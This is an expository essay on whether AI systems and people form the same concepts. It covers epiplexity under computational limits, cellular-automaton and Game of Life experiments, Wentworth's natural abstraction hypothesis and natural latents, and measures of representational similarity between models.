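A million coin flips have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can state that every sequence is equally likely. A million alternating zeros and ones have little of either. Data has high epiplexity only if it contains regularities that take a long program to state, and if using that program shortens the description of the data by more than the program's own length.

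### A million bits from a 128-bit seed

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long string that no fast test can tell from coin flips. A generator that turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits has at most $2^{128}$ possible outputs. Its output therefore contains at most 128 bits of information on Claude Shannon's measure, which does not depend on how much computing an observer can do. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, find the one that reproduces the start of the output, and predict the rest. At a billion billion seeds a second, trying them all would take more than ten trillion years.

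Finzi and colleagues prove that the output looks quite different to a polynomial-time observer, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. For a generator $G$ that stretches a random seed $U_k$ of $k$ bits to $n$ bits,

$$n - 2 - n\varepsilon(k) < H_{\text{Poly}}(G(U_k)) \le n + c, \qquad S_{\text{Poly}}(G(U_k)) \le c + n\varepsilon(k).$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(k)$ is the largest advantage over chance that any polynomial-time test can have in telling the output from true randomness. If $n$ is a million and $\varepsilon(k)$ is one in a trillion, the time-bounded entropy is more than 999,997 bits and the epiplexity exceeds $c$ by at most a millionth of a bit.

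The proof shows that any program that predicted the generator's outputs well could also be used to tell them apart from random strings. Suppose a fast program gave certain million-bit strings enough probability to encode each in 10 fewer bits. Because probabilities sum to one, it could do this for at most one in 1,024 of all million-bit strings, so a truly random string would qualify with probability at most 1 in 1,024. If the generator's outputs qualified noticeably more often, the program could be used to distinguish them from random strings, which by assumption no fast program can do.

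That assumption is substantial. Pseudorandom generators exist only if one-way functions do, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist. The theorem also concerns what happens as seeds get longer, so the figures for a single 128-bit seed are only an illustration.

A limited observer cannot use the generator as a model, even though the generator is a short, fast program, because a model must both produce samples and assign probabilities to given strings within the time limit. Running the generator on random seeds produces samples quickly, but finding the probability of a particular million-bit string means searching for its seed. Anyone who already has the 128-bit seed can predict every bit immediately, so the limited observer lacks information as well as time. The limited observer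 sees only noise where the unlimited observer sees the output of $G$. It has not formed a strange concept of its own, so the example is a poor match for the idea of two minds with rival concepts.

### What trained networks find

Nobody can search all possible programs for the shortest code, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Their rough method measures the area between the curve of the network's prediction error during training and the error's final level. The area is large when the error keeps falling for a long time, which means the network has learned a lot of structure. It is small for pure noise, where the error never falls, and for a trivial pattern, where it drops at once. A stricter method trains a student network on a teacher network's outputs and adds up how far apart their predictions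 are at each step. The rough estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

The first experiments by Finzi and colleagues use elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that hold 0 or 1 and all update together. A rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule and there are 256 rules. They ran rules 15, 30 and 54 for 48 steps on a grid of 64 cells and trained transformers to predict the last row from the first, using 100 million tokens per rule.

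The first row determines the last, so by Shannon's measure the last row adds no information under any of the rules. The networks' results, however, differed greatly between rules. Rule 15 produces periodic patterns, which the networks learned quickly, and both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were low. With rule 30 the networks made no progress, which gave maximal time-bounded entropy and no epiplexity. With rule 54 the error kept falling slowly as the researchers used more computation, and the estimates showed moderate time-bounded entropy and high epiplexity.

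Predicting 48 steps of rule 30 on 64 cells takes only 3,072 lookups in an eight-entry table, which a desktop computer can do in far less than a thousandth of a second. Finzi and colleagues therefore can't be right to describe these outputs as intractable to predict with limited computation. A short, fast program can predict them, so under the definition both quantities should be close to zero for any realistic time limit. The experiment instead measured how well transformers of up to nine layers learn to give the answer without writing out the intermediate steps. In another experiment, with only eight steps of rule 30, a transformer did learn to predict the result as well as possible.

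Finzi and colleagues list the fixed architecture among their sources of error, and they note that one can define an observer by the class of functions it can learn instead of by its running time. Rule 30 fits the definition based on learnable functions better. If so, two systems with equal amounts of computation can find different things because they are built differently, and human and machine concepts could differ even if humans and machines had the same amount of computation.

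The order of the data also matters. Predicting the product of two large primes is easy given the primes, but predicting the primes given the product is very hard, even though both orders contain the same facts. Assuming suitable one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that total time-bounded entropy can depend on the order. They then tested a milder case with chess games from Lichess. Some transformers received each game's moves followed by the final position, and others received the position first. Anyone who knows the rules can work out the position from the moves, but working out the moves from the position requires guessing how the game got there.

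At small computing budgets the order made no difference, perhaps because the networks had learned only surface statistics. With more computation, the data was harder for the position-first networks to predict, but they also extracted more structure from it. Finzi and colleagues then gave a 10-million-parameter network from each group 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two networks did equally well on hard chess puzzles, but the position-first network was considerably more accurate at sorting positions into nine grades of advantage. Both groups had the same games and the same limits, so systems can learn different things even when their limits are the same.

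### Finding more than the source used

A system that predicts data may need ideas that played no part in producing it. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story, a model has to work out who did it from the clues. The author may have chosen the murderer first and added the clues afterwards, without ever having to work out the answer from them.

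In a small version of this, a program drew up a random table of probabilities for which of eight symbols follows which, then used the table to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. Transformers received the sequence and part of the table. The best strategy was to use the probabilities provided and estimate the missing ones by counting what had followed each symbol so far, although the program that generated the data did no estimating. The transformers' final error matched the theoretical value for this strategy, and estimated epiplexity was higher than when they received all of the table or none of it.

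The same may hold for a language model, which learns from text without access to what the writers saw or intended. To predict the text well, the model may form concepts that help it infer those things, including concepts the writers themselves didn't need. The experiment does not show that language models do this. A person who reads detective stories is also in the model's position.

### Gliders

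The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life gives a clear example of how limits on computation can change concepts. The game runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives only if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive only if it has exactly three. These rules produce still blocks, oscillators that blink, and gliders, which are groups of five live cells that reappear every four steps one cell further along a diagonal.

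Suppose two observers have to predict a Game of Life board of a million cells 400 steps ahead. The first can compute all 400 million cell updates, so it runs the rule, and its model is only as long as the rule. The second can't do that many updates, but it can learn to spot gliders and predict that each will move 100 cells along its diagonal unless it hits something. To predict collisions, it also has to know what else may be on the board and what happens in each kind of collision, so its model is much longer than the first observer's, and its predictions are still less accurate.

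So it is the weaker observer who needs the larger stock of concepts. Finzi and colleagues make this their definition of emergence. Let $\Phi$ be the rule for one step, $\Phi^k$ the result of $k$ steps, and $T_1$ a time limit that becomes negligible beside $T_2$ as the board grows. The system is emergent if

$$S_{T_1}(\Phi(X)\mid X) - S_{T_2}(\Phi(X)\mid X) = \Theta(1)$$

$$S_{T_1}(\Phi^k(X)\mid X) - S_{T_2}(\Phi^k(X)\mid X) = \omega(1)$$

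where both observers also know the board size and the number of steps. For a single step the two find almost the same amount of structure, with a gap that stays bounded. Over many steps, the weaker observer's epiplexity exceeds the stronger one's by an amount that grows without limit. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, and they expect a proof to be difficult.

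The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the Game of Life for a similar purpose in his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*. He argued that a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every cell. Someone who thinks in gliders risks error to save an enormous amount of computation. Dennett wanted to show that beliefs are real in this sense. He also accepted that creatures with other senses or interests might pick out real patterns that we miss.

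A short program could also play chess perfectly by examining every possible continuation, if it had enough time. The rules fit into a few hundred bytes, but AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that taught itself the game, uses a network with tens of millions of parameters. Knowing the relative value of a knight and a bishop helps only a player who cannot calculate to the end of the game. The Rubik's cube table, which looked unlike human knowledge, also has a short description, because a short program could generate it by trying every sequence of moves.

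An observer with limited computation can sometimes learn a system's overall behaviour but not predict its exact state. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on the Lorenz equations, a simple chaotic system in which tiny differences at the start grow until forecasts fail. When they asked for the state far enough ahead, the model did about equally well with or without the starting point. It still learned roughly where the system spends its time, a region shaped like a butterfly. Similarly, someone can know a country's climate without being able to forecast its weather for a given day next year.

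### One jump or sixteen

Finzi and colleagues looked for the switch from gliders to the rule itself using rule 54, which also produces moving patterns that collide. They ran the rule for 64 steps and compared two ways of predicting the last row. Direct models predicted it from the first row in one jump. Step-by-step models had to write out intermediate rows at equal intervals, in 2, 4, 8 or 16 stages. The networks were 16 to 128 units wide and 1 to 32 layers deep. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers counted the intermediate rows toward the step-by-step models' running time and code length.

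Only the 16-stage models beat the direct ones. Finzi and colleagues think that with fewer stages, the extra work of writing out more rows outweighed the benefit of slightly easier predictions. Counting the possible inputs supports this. With 16 stages, each stage covers four steps, so a cell's new value depends on nine cells in the previous row, which have 512 possible combinations. With eight stages, it depends on 17 cells, which have 131,072.

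At low budgets, the direct models gave the shorter total description. As the budget grew, that description got shorter and its epiplexity rose. Above a threshold budget, the 16-stage models gave the shorter description instead, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues conclude that models below the threshold have to learn more and more kinds of gliders and collisions, and that models above it probably learn the rule and run it.

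This would be good evidence that more computation can change the kind of structure a system finds, since the better model works without gliders rather than refining them. However, Finzi and colleagues infer the gliders from the number of bits and do not report looking for them inside the networks. The step-by-step models were also trained on the correct intermediate rows, which guided them to the short solution. Without those targets, a network with the same amount of computation might have kept learning more gliders. Finzi and colleagues regard the pattern as unusual. With natural data, they expect more computation to reveal more structure, because the equivalent of running the rule would be simulating the world from the laws of physics, which would take more computation than any physical observer could have.

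### From different structure to different meaning

The third step of the argument, from different compressions to different concepts, needs more than a difference in epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure "irrespective of its content". Two models of the feeder, one with a clock and one with a light sensor, might both take 300 bits. One model may also be twice as long as another because it contains everything in the shorter one plus some detail. A naturalist who can tell forty warblers apart has a longer model of birds than a neighbour who knows only "warbler", but they still understand each other.

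Epiplexity also describes the best possible model at a given compute budget, which a real learner may never reach. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) calls it a static quantity that does not depend on how learning takes place. Two networks with the same budget could therefore end up with different models, neither of them the best. Developers also cannot easily train a network to increase epiplexity. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that existing estimates do not provide a low-compute signal for each batch of training data, and that even such a signal would control only how much structure the network found.

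Where the structure does differ in kind, translation may still be easy. "Glider" has a short definition in terms of live and dead cells, and an observer who has always run the rule could learn it in a minute. The weaker observer can state the rule and apply it correctly on a small board. Both are talking about the same cells, which is the shared background that Davidson thought an interpreter needs. The worry about the machine that sorted a thousand objects was that a translation might be too long to hold in mind. Here the translation is only two sentences long, but the weaker observer doesn't have enough computation to use it for 400 steps.

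An explanation therefore helps only if its recipient has enough computation to use it. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the theory to markets, gives the example of a program that simulates financial crises. A learner who sees only the simulated prices has a lot of structure to discover, but the remaining epiplexity can fall sharply once the learner is given the program's code. An observer who is too slow to run the Game of Life gets no such benefit from knowing its rule.

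The theorems concern extreme differences in computation. The pseudorandom result compares polynomial-time observers with unlimited ones, and the definition of emergence requires the ratio between two time limits to grow without bound. People and current AI systems differ by some large but finite factor. Finzi and colleagues think smaller gaps probably matter too, and cite cryptographic schemes that rely on such gaps, including one from 1978 in which an eavesdropper needs roughly the square of the honest users' time. But they have not proved a similar result about learning. Their proof that high-epiplexity data exists guarantees only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the data's length, which is about 20 for a length of a million. The proof does not identify any such data.

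Finzi and colleagues' estimates for natural data give a better idea of the effect of a moderate gap in computation. At the budget they tested, text contained the most structure, chess games came next, and small images had the least, with more than 99 percent of their information unpredictable. Using published results on how language models improve with size and data, they derive that epiplexity grows roughly as the budget to the power of 0.19 while computation is scarce. A system with ten times the computation would then find about 55 percent more structure, and one with a thousand times the computation would find 3.7 times as much. Even the larger increase could consist entirely of finer distinctions within the same concepts.

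### Who fails to understand whom?

If limits do cause a failure of understanding, it may run in only one direction. Any program that finishes within a short time limit also finishes within a longer one, so a stronger observer can use every model that is available to a weaker one. Its shortest total description can therefore never be longer:

$$S_{T'}(X) + H_{T'}(X) \le S_T(X) + H_T(X) \quad \text{whenever } T' \ge T.$$

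An observer who can run the Game of Life for 400 steps can also track gliders, but one who can only track gliders cannot run the rule. By analogy, a machine that can do more computation than people can could use any concept that people use, while people could not use all of the machine's concepts. Translation would then work in only one direction, a case Davidson mentions only in a parenthesis.

Chess engines seem to be an example. Grandmasters improve by studying the engines' moves but can't fully explain them. *The Legibility Problem*, an Asimov Press essay on scientific discoveries that people might not understand, warns that AI-made science could likewise use concepts that don't correspond to ours. Chess is only weak support for this, because a grandmaster who can't explain a move can still describe it exactly, play it, and see that it wins. The move may be hard to explain because it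 depends on so many variations, even though a person could follow each one.

An engine can examine any line a grandmaster considers, but that doesn't mean it has the grandmaster's concept of the initiative, because being able to run a model is different from having it. An observer that predicts the Game of Life perfectly by running the rule has no reason to look for gliders, and it may not know what a person means by "glider" until someone teaches it. The inequality guarantees that the observer could learn the concept, but not that a stronger system will already understand a weaker one.

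The inequality also assumes that one observer can run every model the other can, which does not hold for people and transformers. The person with squared paper can work out 48 steps of rule 30, which the transformers failed to learn, but could not read the 100 million tokens they trained on. If each side can run models that the other can't, each may find structure that the other misses. Tools can narrow the difference in both directions. A person with a laptop can run the rule on millions of grids, and a transformer that writes out its intermediate steps no longer has to do the whole calculation at once.

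## Would any capable learner arrive at the same concepts?

Systems with different limits could still arrive at the same concepts if the world makes some concepts much more useful than others. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has developed this idea, called the natural abstraction hypothesis, since about 2020. A natural abstraction is a compact summary of part of the world that we expect many different learners to use.

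The hypothesis makes one claim about the world and one about learners. The first is that complicated systems have short summaries that are enough to predict their effects on other things. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives the example of a rotating gear. It contains a huge number of atoms, but someone who knows its angle and speed can predict most of what it will do to the rest of the machine. You can also work out the speed from any small patch, using the average velocity of the atoms there and their distance from the axle. Information about a single atom's velocity is lost to noise before it reaches distant patches.

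The claim about learners is that people, machines and other cognitive systems mostly use the same summaries. This doesn't follow from the claim about the world. A learner could track a gear's speed and temperature separately, or track only a weighted sum of the two, and there are infinitely many possible weights. So the hypothesis also requires that the summaries learners use form a nearly discrete set, with clear gaps between them. Without the gaps, a machine's "bird" might differ slightly from ours at every boundary. The hypothesis allows learners to lack some concepts. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will pick it up from a few examples.

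### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical condition under which one learner's concept must be recoverable from another's. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each model explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity that the agent infers rather than observes. Alice's latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy:

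$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \varepsilon$$

Mediation means that once you know $\Lambda$, you can learn nothing more about $X_2$ from $X_1$. Redundancy means that you can work out $\Lambda$ from either observation alone, with at most $\varepsilon$ bits of uncertainty left.

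The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Measuring either of two well-separated chunks of the gas gives you a very precise estimate of the temperature of both. Once you know the temperature, the exact positions and velocities of the molecules in one chunk are almost no help in predicting those in the other, because the motion is chaotic.

The bias of a coin is a similar case. Suppose Carol tosses a coin in two batches of 1,000 and starts out considering every bias equally likely. If the first batch has 700 heads, she should expect about 700 in the second. But if she already knows the bias, the first batch doesn't help her predict the second. She can also estimate the bias from either batch alone to within about three percentage points. If she rounded the bias to the nearest tenth, it would be easier to recover from a single batch, but the batches would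 no longer be quite independent given the rounded value, because an unusually high count in one would still suggest a high count in the other.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, any latent of Bob's that also satisfies mediation determines it. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, Alice's latent is a function of $X_1$ and also a function of $X_2$, and the two functions always give the same value. Given Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so the values of the two functions are independent too. Independent values can always be equal only if neither varies, so Bob's latent must determine the value of Alice's.

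This reasoning uses only the redundancy of Alice's latent, so it also covers summaries that leave something out. Suppose she tracks only whether heads or tails came up more often in Carol's first batch, and Bob tracks the bias. Someone who has seen only the second batch can usually tell which side won the first, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, most of it from coins that are nearly fair. In approximate cases like this, Bob's latent leaves at most

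$$\varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

bits of uncertainty about Alice's, where the two terms measure how far Bob's latent falls short of mediation and Alice's of redundancy. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, so the bound is about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob might use all of $X_1$ as his latent, which trivially satisfies mediation because $X_2$ adds no information about $X_1$ once $X_1$ is known. For the guarantee to hold in that case, Alice's latent must be recoverable from $X_1$ alone. Bob might equally use $X_2$, so her latent must also be recoverable from $X_2$ alone.

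The guarantee works in one direction. If Bob tracks every molecule in one chunk of the gas, he can calculate Alice's temperature, but she can't work out the state of each molecule from the temperature. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, but they match only in the information they carry. Quine's linguist can't use the theorem to choose between "a rabbit is here" and "an undetached rabbit part is here", because both carry the same information and so count as the same latent.

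### What Alice and Bob must already share

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, although they may disagree about anything else. This excludes many cases where computational limits matter. In the Game of Life, the observer who tracks gliders makes less accurate predictions than the one who runs the rule, so the theorem doesn't establish whether either could recover the other's concepts.

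Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge in a forum post, *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, that they don't know how to handle predictions that only roughly agree. They still tried the method on measurements of about 150 iris flowers. They ran a standard clustering program twice, from different starting conditions, and compared the labels it gave the flowers. The labels in each run carried about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing a flower's label in one run left about 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label in the other. The two runs agreed well, but they used the same program, so the result is weak evidence about learners as different as people and machines.

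Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with two particles that are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right. Either particle's position tells you which side they are on. But if you describe them by their centre of mass and the distance between them, as physicists often do, the distance tells you nothing about the side. The redundancy is gone, although both descriptions contain the same facts. In the post with Lorell, Wentworth deals with this by assuming that different agents converge on what is near what in space and time, and dividing the world up accordingly. This assumption is plausible for a person and a robot in the same room, but less obviously so for a system that has learned only from text.

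The most relevant objection from Chan and colleagues is that information theory doesn't account for how much computation a task takes. They give the example of a one-way permutation, a function whose output contains all the information in its input, although nobody can feasibly recover the input from it. They wrote before the 2025 theorem, but their objection applies to it too. The theorem guarantees that Alice's concept is a function of Bob's, but not that anyone could compute that function. A person's concept could be present in a machine's internal states in this sense and still be impossible to find there.

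Some pairs of observations also have no natural latent. An exact one exists only when each observation alone determines some quantity and the two are independent given its value. Even when one exists, the theorem shows only that other agents could recover it from their own latents, not that they would use it. In 2023, Chan and colleagues found no theorem showing that learners converge on the same abstractions or that those abstractions are discrete, and they found no major experiments.

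Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect convergence. A natural latent contains the least information of any mediating latent, so a learner with little bandwidth should tend to use it when predicting one observation from the other. It also contains everything that you could recover from either observation alone, so a learner with unreliable inputs should tend to track it. Both reasons assume some limit on the learner, so a system with ample bandwidth and reliable inputs would have less reason to use natural latents.

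### Learning a word from one example

Wentworth and Lorell's best argument that people already share a set of possible concepts comes from how children learn words. Children need only a handful of examples to learn a new word, and sometimes only one. Suppose a child's visual input consisted of a million bits, and a word could stand for any rule that sorts possible inputs into yes and no. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible inputs and therefore

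$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

possible rules. An example with a yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit, so the child could need as many as $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ examples to identify the right rule. That number has over 300,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

The child must therefore have ruled out nearly all of these meanings before hearing the word. The post suggests that she has already sorted what she sees into clusters and only has to learn which word goes with which cluster, so one example of each word might be enough. Her clusters must also roughly match those of the adults around her, or she would keep learning the wrong meanings.

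This is strong evidence that people share a narrow set of candidate meanings, but it doesn't show where the set comes from, because the child and the adults have the same kind of brain as well as the same surroundings. Griffiths's account of human limits gives a reason to think the brain contributes a lot, since a learner with so little data needs a strong inductive bias. A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens has much more data. Like the child, it still has to rule out nearly all possible rules in advance, because 30 trillion yes-or-no answers would distinguish only a tiny fraction of them. But it can start with far more candidates than a child can, and they need not be the same ones.

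### Abstractions that do not fit in a brain

Wentworth expects AI systems to use mostly concepts that people could also use, even if nobody uses them yet. He makes an exception for systems with enormous hardware, which could use brute force to handle abstractions too large for a human brain. His example is the DNA sequence that similar trees share. The sequence in one tree predicts much of the sequence in the others, so it could be a natural abstraction. If only one tree were left on Earth, most of its sequence would predict nothing about anything far away. The shared sequence is also at least hundreds of millions of letters long, which is too long for anyone to hold in mind.

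The exception amounts to accepting part of the claim that different limits produce different concepts. A machine with enough memory to think with summaries of this size will have concepts that people lack because of their limits, even if every one of those concepts is natural. These concepts wouldn't be incommensurable with ours, because a translation exists, though it is too long for anyone to grasp as a whole. The same was true of the machine whose sorting rule combined four hundred ordinary features. Biologists can store a genome, search it and compare it with others, and they understand what each letter stands for. Wentworth doesn't say how much hardware a system would need before the exception applied.

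### Alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, expects AI concepts to differ from ours much more than Wentworth does. Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) quotes him as saying that an AI system does not build its thoughts from human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Even if we could see past the numbers inside GPT-3, he argues, we would probably find little that translated well into human thinking. Wentworth thinks there is perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right.

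Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is more moderate than the passage. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system, because they are part of the natural world that any learner has to predict. He expects less agreement on concepts connected with action, and much less on what he calls reflective concepts, which depend partly on the thinker's own internal workings. One example he gives is the concept "easy to understand". A machine that never experienced effort might lack this concept and instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method worked on them. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective, so he expects the greatest differences in the concepts that matter most for alignment.

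The concept "easy to understand", for example, depends on computational limits. People use it because they have limited time and attention, and a system with other limits would find other things easy. But a machine that has to predict people needs to know what they find easy. One commenter points out that we could learn to predict what an intelligent alien finds easy to understand without consulting our own sense of effort. A machine could likewise learn "easy for a human" as a fact about humans. Its concept would then cover the same things as ours, although the machine would have no reason to apply it to itself.

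It's also hard to say which concepts are reflective. Another commenter lists "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not reflective. Someone else objects that people disagree about whether a couple with a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce was ever married, depending on how much weight they give to religion and law.

### Does the observer decide?

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), another forum post, attributes convergence almost entirely to similarities between the learners. It argues that two systems will form the same abstractions only if they have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue" that an otherwise identical system forms with a colour camera.

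The post illustrates the effects of constraints and goals with a game on a grid of 36 black or white pixels. The player moves a cursor, can flip the pixel under it, and scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can play perfectly from a list of instructions for each pixel, so it needs no concept of a top half. A program that has to be short will probably use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". If the scoring changes to reward white pixels around the edge and black ones in the middle, a short program will use "edge" and "middle" instead.

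The game is a poor test of the natural abstraction hypothesis because it always starts from a random arrangement. No pixel carries information about any other, so the grid has no natural summary that players could converge on. The only useful groupings come from the scoring. One commenter suggests putting both players on the same board. Each would then have to predict the other's moves, so the player scoring by halves would have a reason to learn about the edge.

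Wentworth replies that differences caused by different surroundings don't count against his hypothesis. He thinks that different senses delay convergence rather than prevent it, since people can't see infrared or radio waves but found both concepts useful as their abilities grew. He accepts that the hypothesis would be false if systems achieved general abilities, under constraints and goals that rewarded them, but failed to converge because those constraints or goals differed. Such a case would test the hypothesis only if we could measure general ability independently of the concepts a system has. Otherwise, a defender could always say that a system without the expected concept was not yet capable enough.

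He also says that natural abstractions take less computation to use than the alternatives, but that a system could reason correctly without them, for example by simulating everything at the level of quantum physics. This might take exponentially more computation. No physical system could avoid all abstractions this way, but one with more computing power than people have could still avoid some that people need, just as the observer who runs the Game of Life doesn't need the concept of a glider.

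### Convergence without natural abstractions

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (May 2026) accepts that many learners converge but explains it by analogy with evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar shapes, although their ancestors looked very different, because all had to swim fast without wasting energy. The shape also depended on the spine they inherited. Squid, which have no spine, hunt in the same water but look nothing like sharks. Likewise, learners should form similar abstractions when they face similar data and pressures, but this may also depend on features they happen to share.

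The main pressure towards shared concepts is the need to save computation. An atom-by-atom description of an apple would involve about $10^{25}$ quantities, but for many purposes its position and momentum are enough. According to the post, aliens should therefore have arithmetic, geometry and rough notions of objects and causes. If they live at our scale, they should also have concepts of liquids, containers and tools, and if they study Earth or learn from human data, they should have concepts of apples, chairs and money.

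The agreement could break down if the learner's architecture, objective or method of optimisation changed. Image classifiers agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples, but a barely visible change to the pixels can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. Classifiers required to give consistent answers at several resolutions make mistakes that people find much easier to understand. So agreement on ordinary photographs doesn't show that a classifier has our concept of an apple, and how closely its concept matches ours depends partly on how its designers built it.

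The post separates two explanations that evidence of convergence usually leaves tangled. If two systems form the same concept, the reason may be that the world has a summary that every learner needs, or that the systems resemble each other. Most of the models that researchers compare have similar architectures and learn from photographs and text that people produced. Their agreement therefore doesn't tell us what a very different learner would do. (The same problem affects the Platonic representation hypothesis, a related claim that the internal representations of AI models are converging.)

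A commenter on the post objects that the relevant pressures are nearly universal, since every learner has to predict well and use time and memory efficiently. If these pressures are enough for convergence, the distinction between convergent and natural abstractions loses most of its importance. The commenter adds that a hypothesis requiring learners to share more than this would be weaker and therefore less interesting.

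This is a good objection, but it leaves out how much computing power each learner has. Both observers in the Game of Life want accurate predictions with as little computation as possible, but only the weaker one needs the concept of a glider. Every learner has reason to save computation, but how much it has to save affects which concepts are worth having. The objection works better for summaries that remain the most efficient option over a wide range of computing power, as the temperature of a gas probably does. Even a machine with a billion times our computing power couldn't track every molecule in a room.

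### "Apple" and "good"

"Apple" is a strong candidate for this kind of summary. Apples hold together as objects, look similar from different sides and grow in large numbers on trees with much the same DNA. A learner that sees part of one can predict the rest, whatever its goals are. It therefore has good reason to form a concept close to ours, though the concept's boundaries may still differ, as the toaster example shows.

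"Good" has less of this support. People judge whether something is good rather than seeing it as they see the redness of an apple, and they disagree about it more than they do about fruit, especially between cultures. Wentworth once gave a probability of at least 85 percent that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but he was less certain about human values themselves, partly because of these disagreements. The commenter who thinks the pressures are nearly universal also guesses that "good" is not a natural abstraction. Another suggests that ideas of goodness come from being an intelligent social primate that cooperates with large numbers of non-relatives. If so, human cultures would share these ideas, but intelligent creatures that lived like ants might lack them.

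A language model can learn a concept of good without being a primate, because people have written a great deal about good and bad actions, and knowing what they would say helps the model predict their writing. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* reports that some people see Anthropic's model Claude Opus 3 as evidence that training can find a general, perhaps natural, concept of good. If they are right, other capable learners should find it too, and it should survive further training. If the concept instead depends on how the particular model learned, it may match ours in almost every conversation but diverge when a system optimises strongly for it. The post leaves open which of these is true. Such a divergence would also be harder to notice than one over apples, because we can cut open a disputed apple but have no similar test for whether an outcome is good.

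## Do the representations of models match each other's and ours?

If capable learners tend to arrive at the same concepts, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts, their representations should resemble each other. Researchers can check this by giving two models the same inputs and recording the numbers inside each. They can't compare those numbers directly, because one model may encode a robin as 768 numbers and another as 4,096, and the fifth number in one list doesn't correspond to the fifth in the other. Instead, they compare how similar the items are to one another within each model. Given a robin, a sparrow and a drone, for example, they can check whether the robin and the sparrow have the most similar representations in both models. Representational similarity is the degree to which the same pairs are alike in two systems.

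### Neighbours and distances

Most of the recent dispute about models concerns two measures. Nearest-neighbour overlap takes each item in turn, lists its $k$ nearest neighbours in each model, and works out what share of them is on both lists. For $n$ items, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

where $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of item $i$'s neighbours in model A. The actual distances don't matter, only who the neighbours are.

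Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, does use the distances, and it uses all of them. For each model it starts with a table that has an entry for every pair of items: the inner product of their representations, measured from the average of all the items. With $A_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ as the entries of the two tables,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} B_{ij}^2}}$$

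Identical tables have a CKA of 1, and multiplying a whole representation by a constant doesn't change the score. If each representation has a single number per input, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation between the two lists of numbers.

Suppose two models place five items at these points along a line:

| | Robin | Sparrow | Penguin | Drone | Kite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 30 | 31 |
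| Model B | 31 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 41 |

Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both models. The robin and the sparrow are nearest to each other, as are the drone and the kite, and the penguin is nearest to the sparrow. The overlap for $k = 1$ is therefore 1. But Model A places the penguin with the other birds, while Model B places it three times as far from the sparrow as the drone is, and CKA is only 0.38. The difference also shows up when two neighbours are counted instead of one, which lowers the overlap to 0.6.

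These scores mean little without a baseline. If we shuffled the names in Model B's row at random, both the one-neighbour overlap and CKA would average 0.25, so 0.38 is not much better than chance. The baseline for CKA also depends on the number of dimensions. With four or more dimensions, a model can place all five items the same distance apart. Two such models have a CKA of 1 however we shuffle the names, although neither has learned anything about birds.

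### Plato and Aristotle

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. They tested this by giving 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture and its caption, they compared the nearest neighbours, meaning the other items that each model represented most similarly. Better language models shared more of these neighbours with the vision models.

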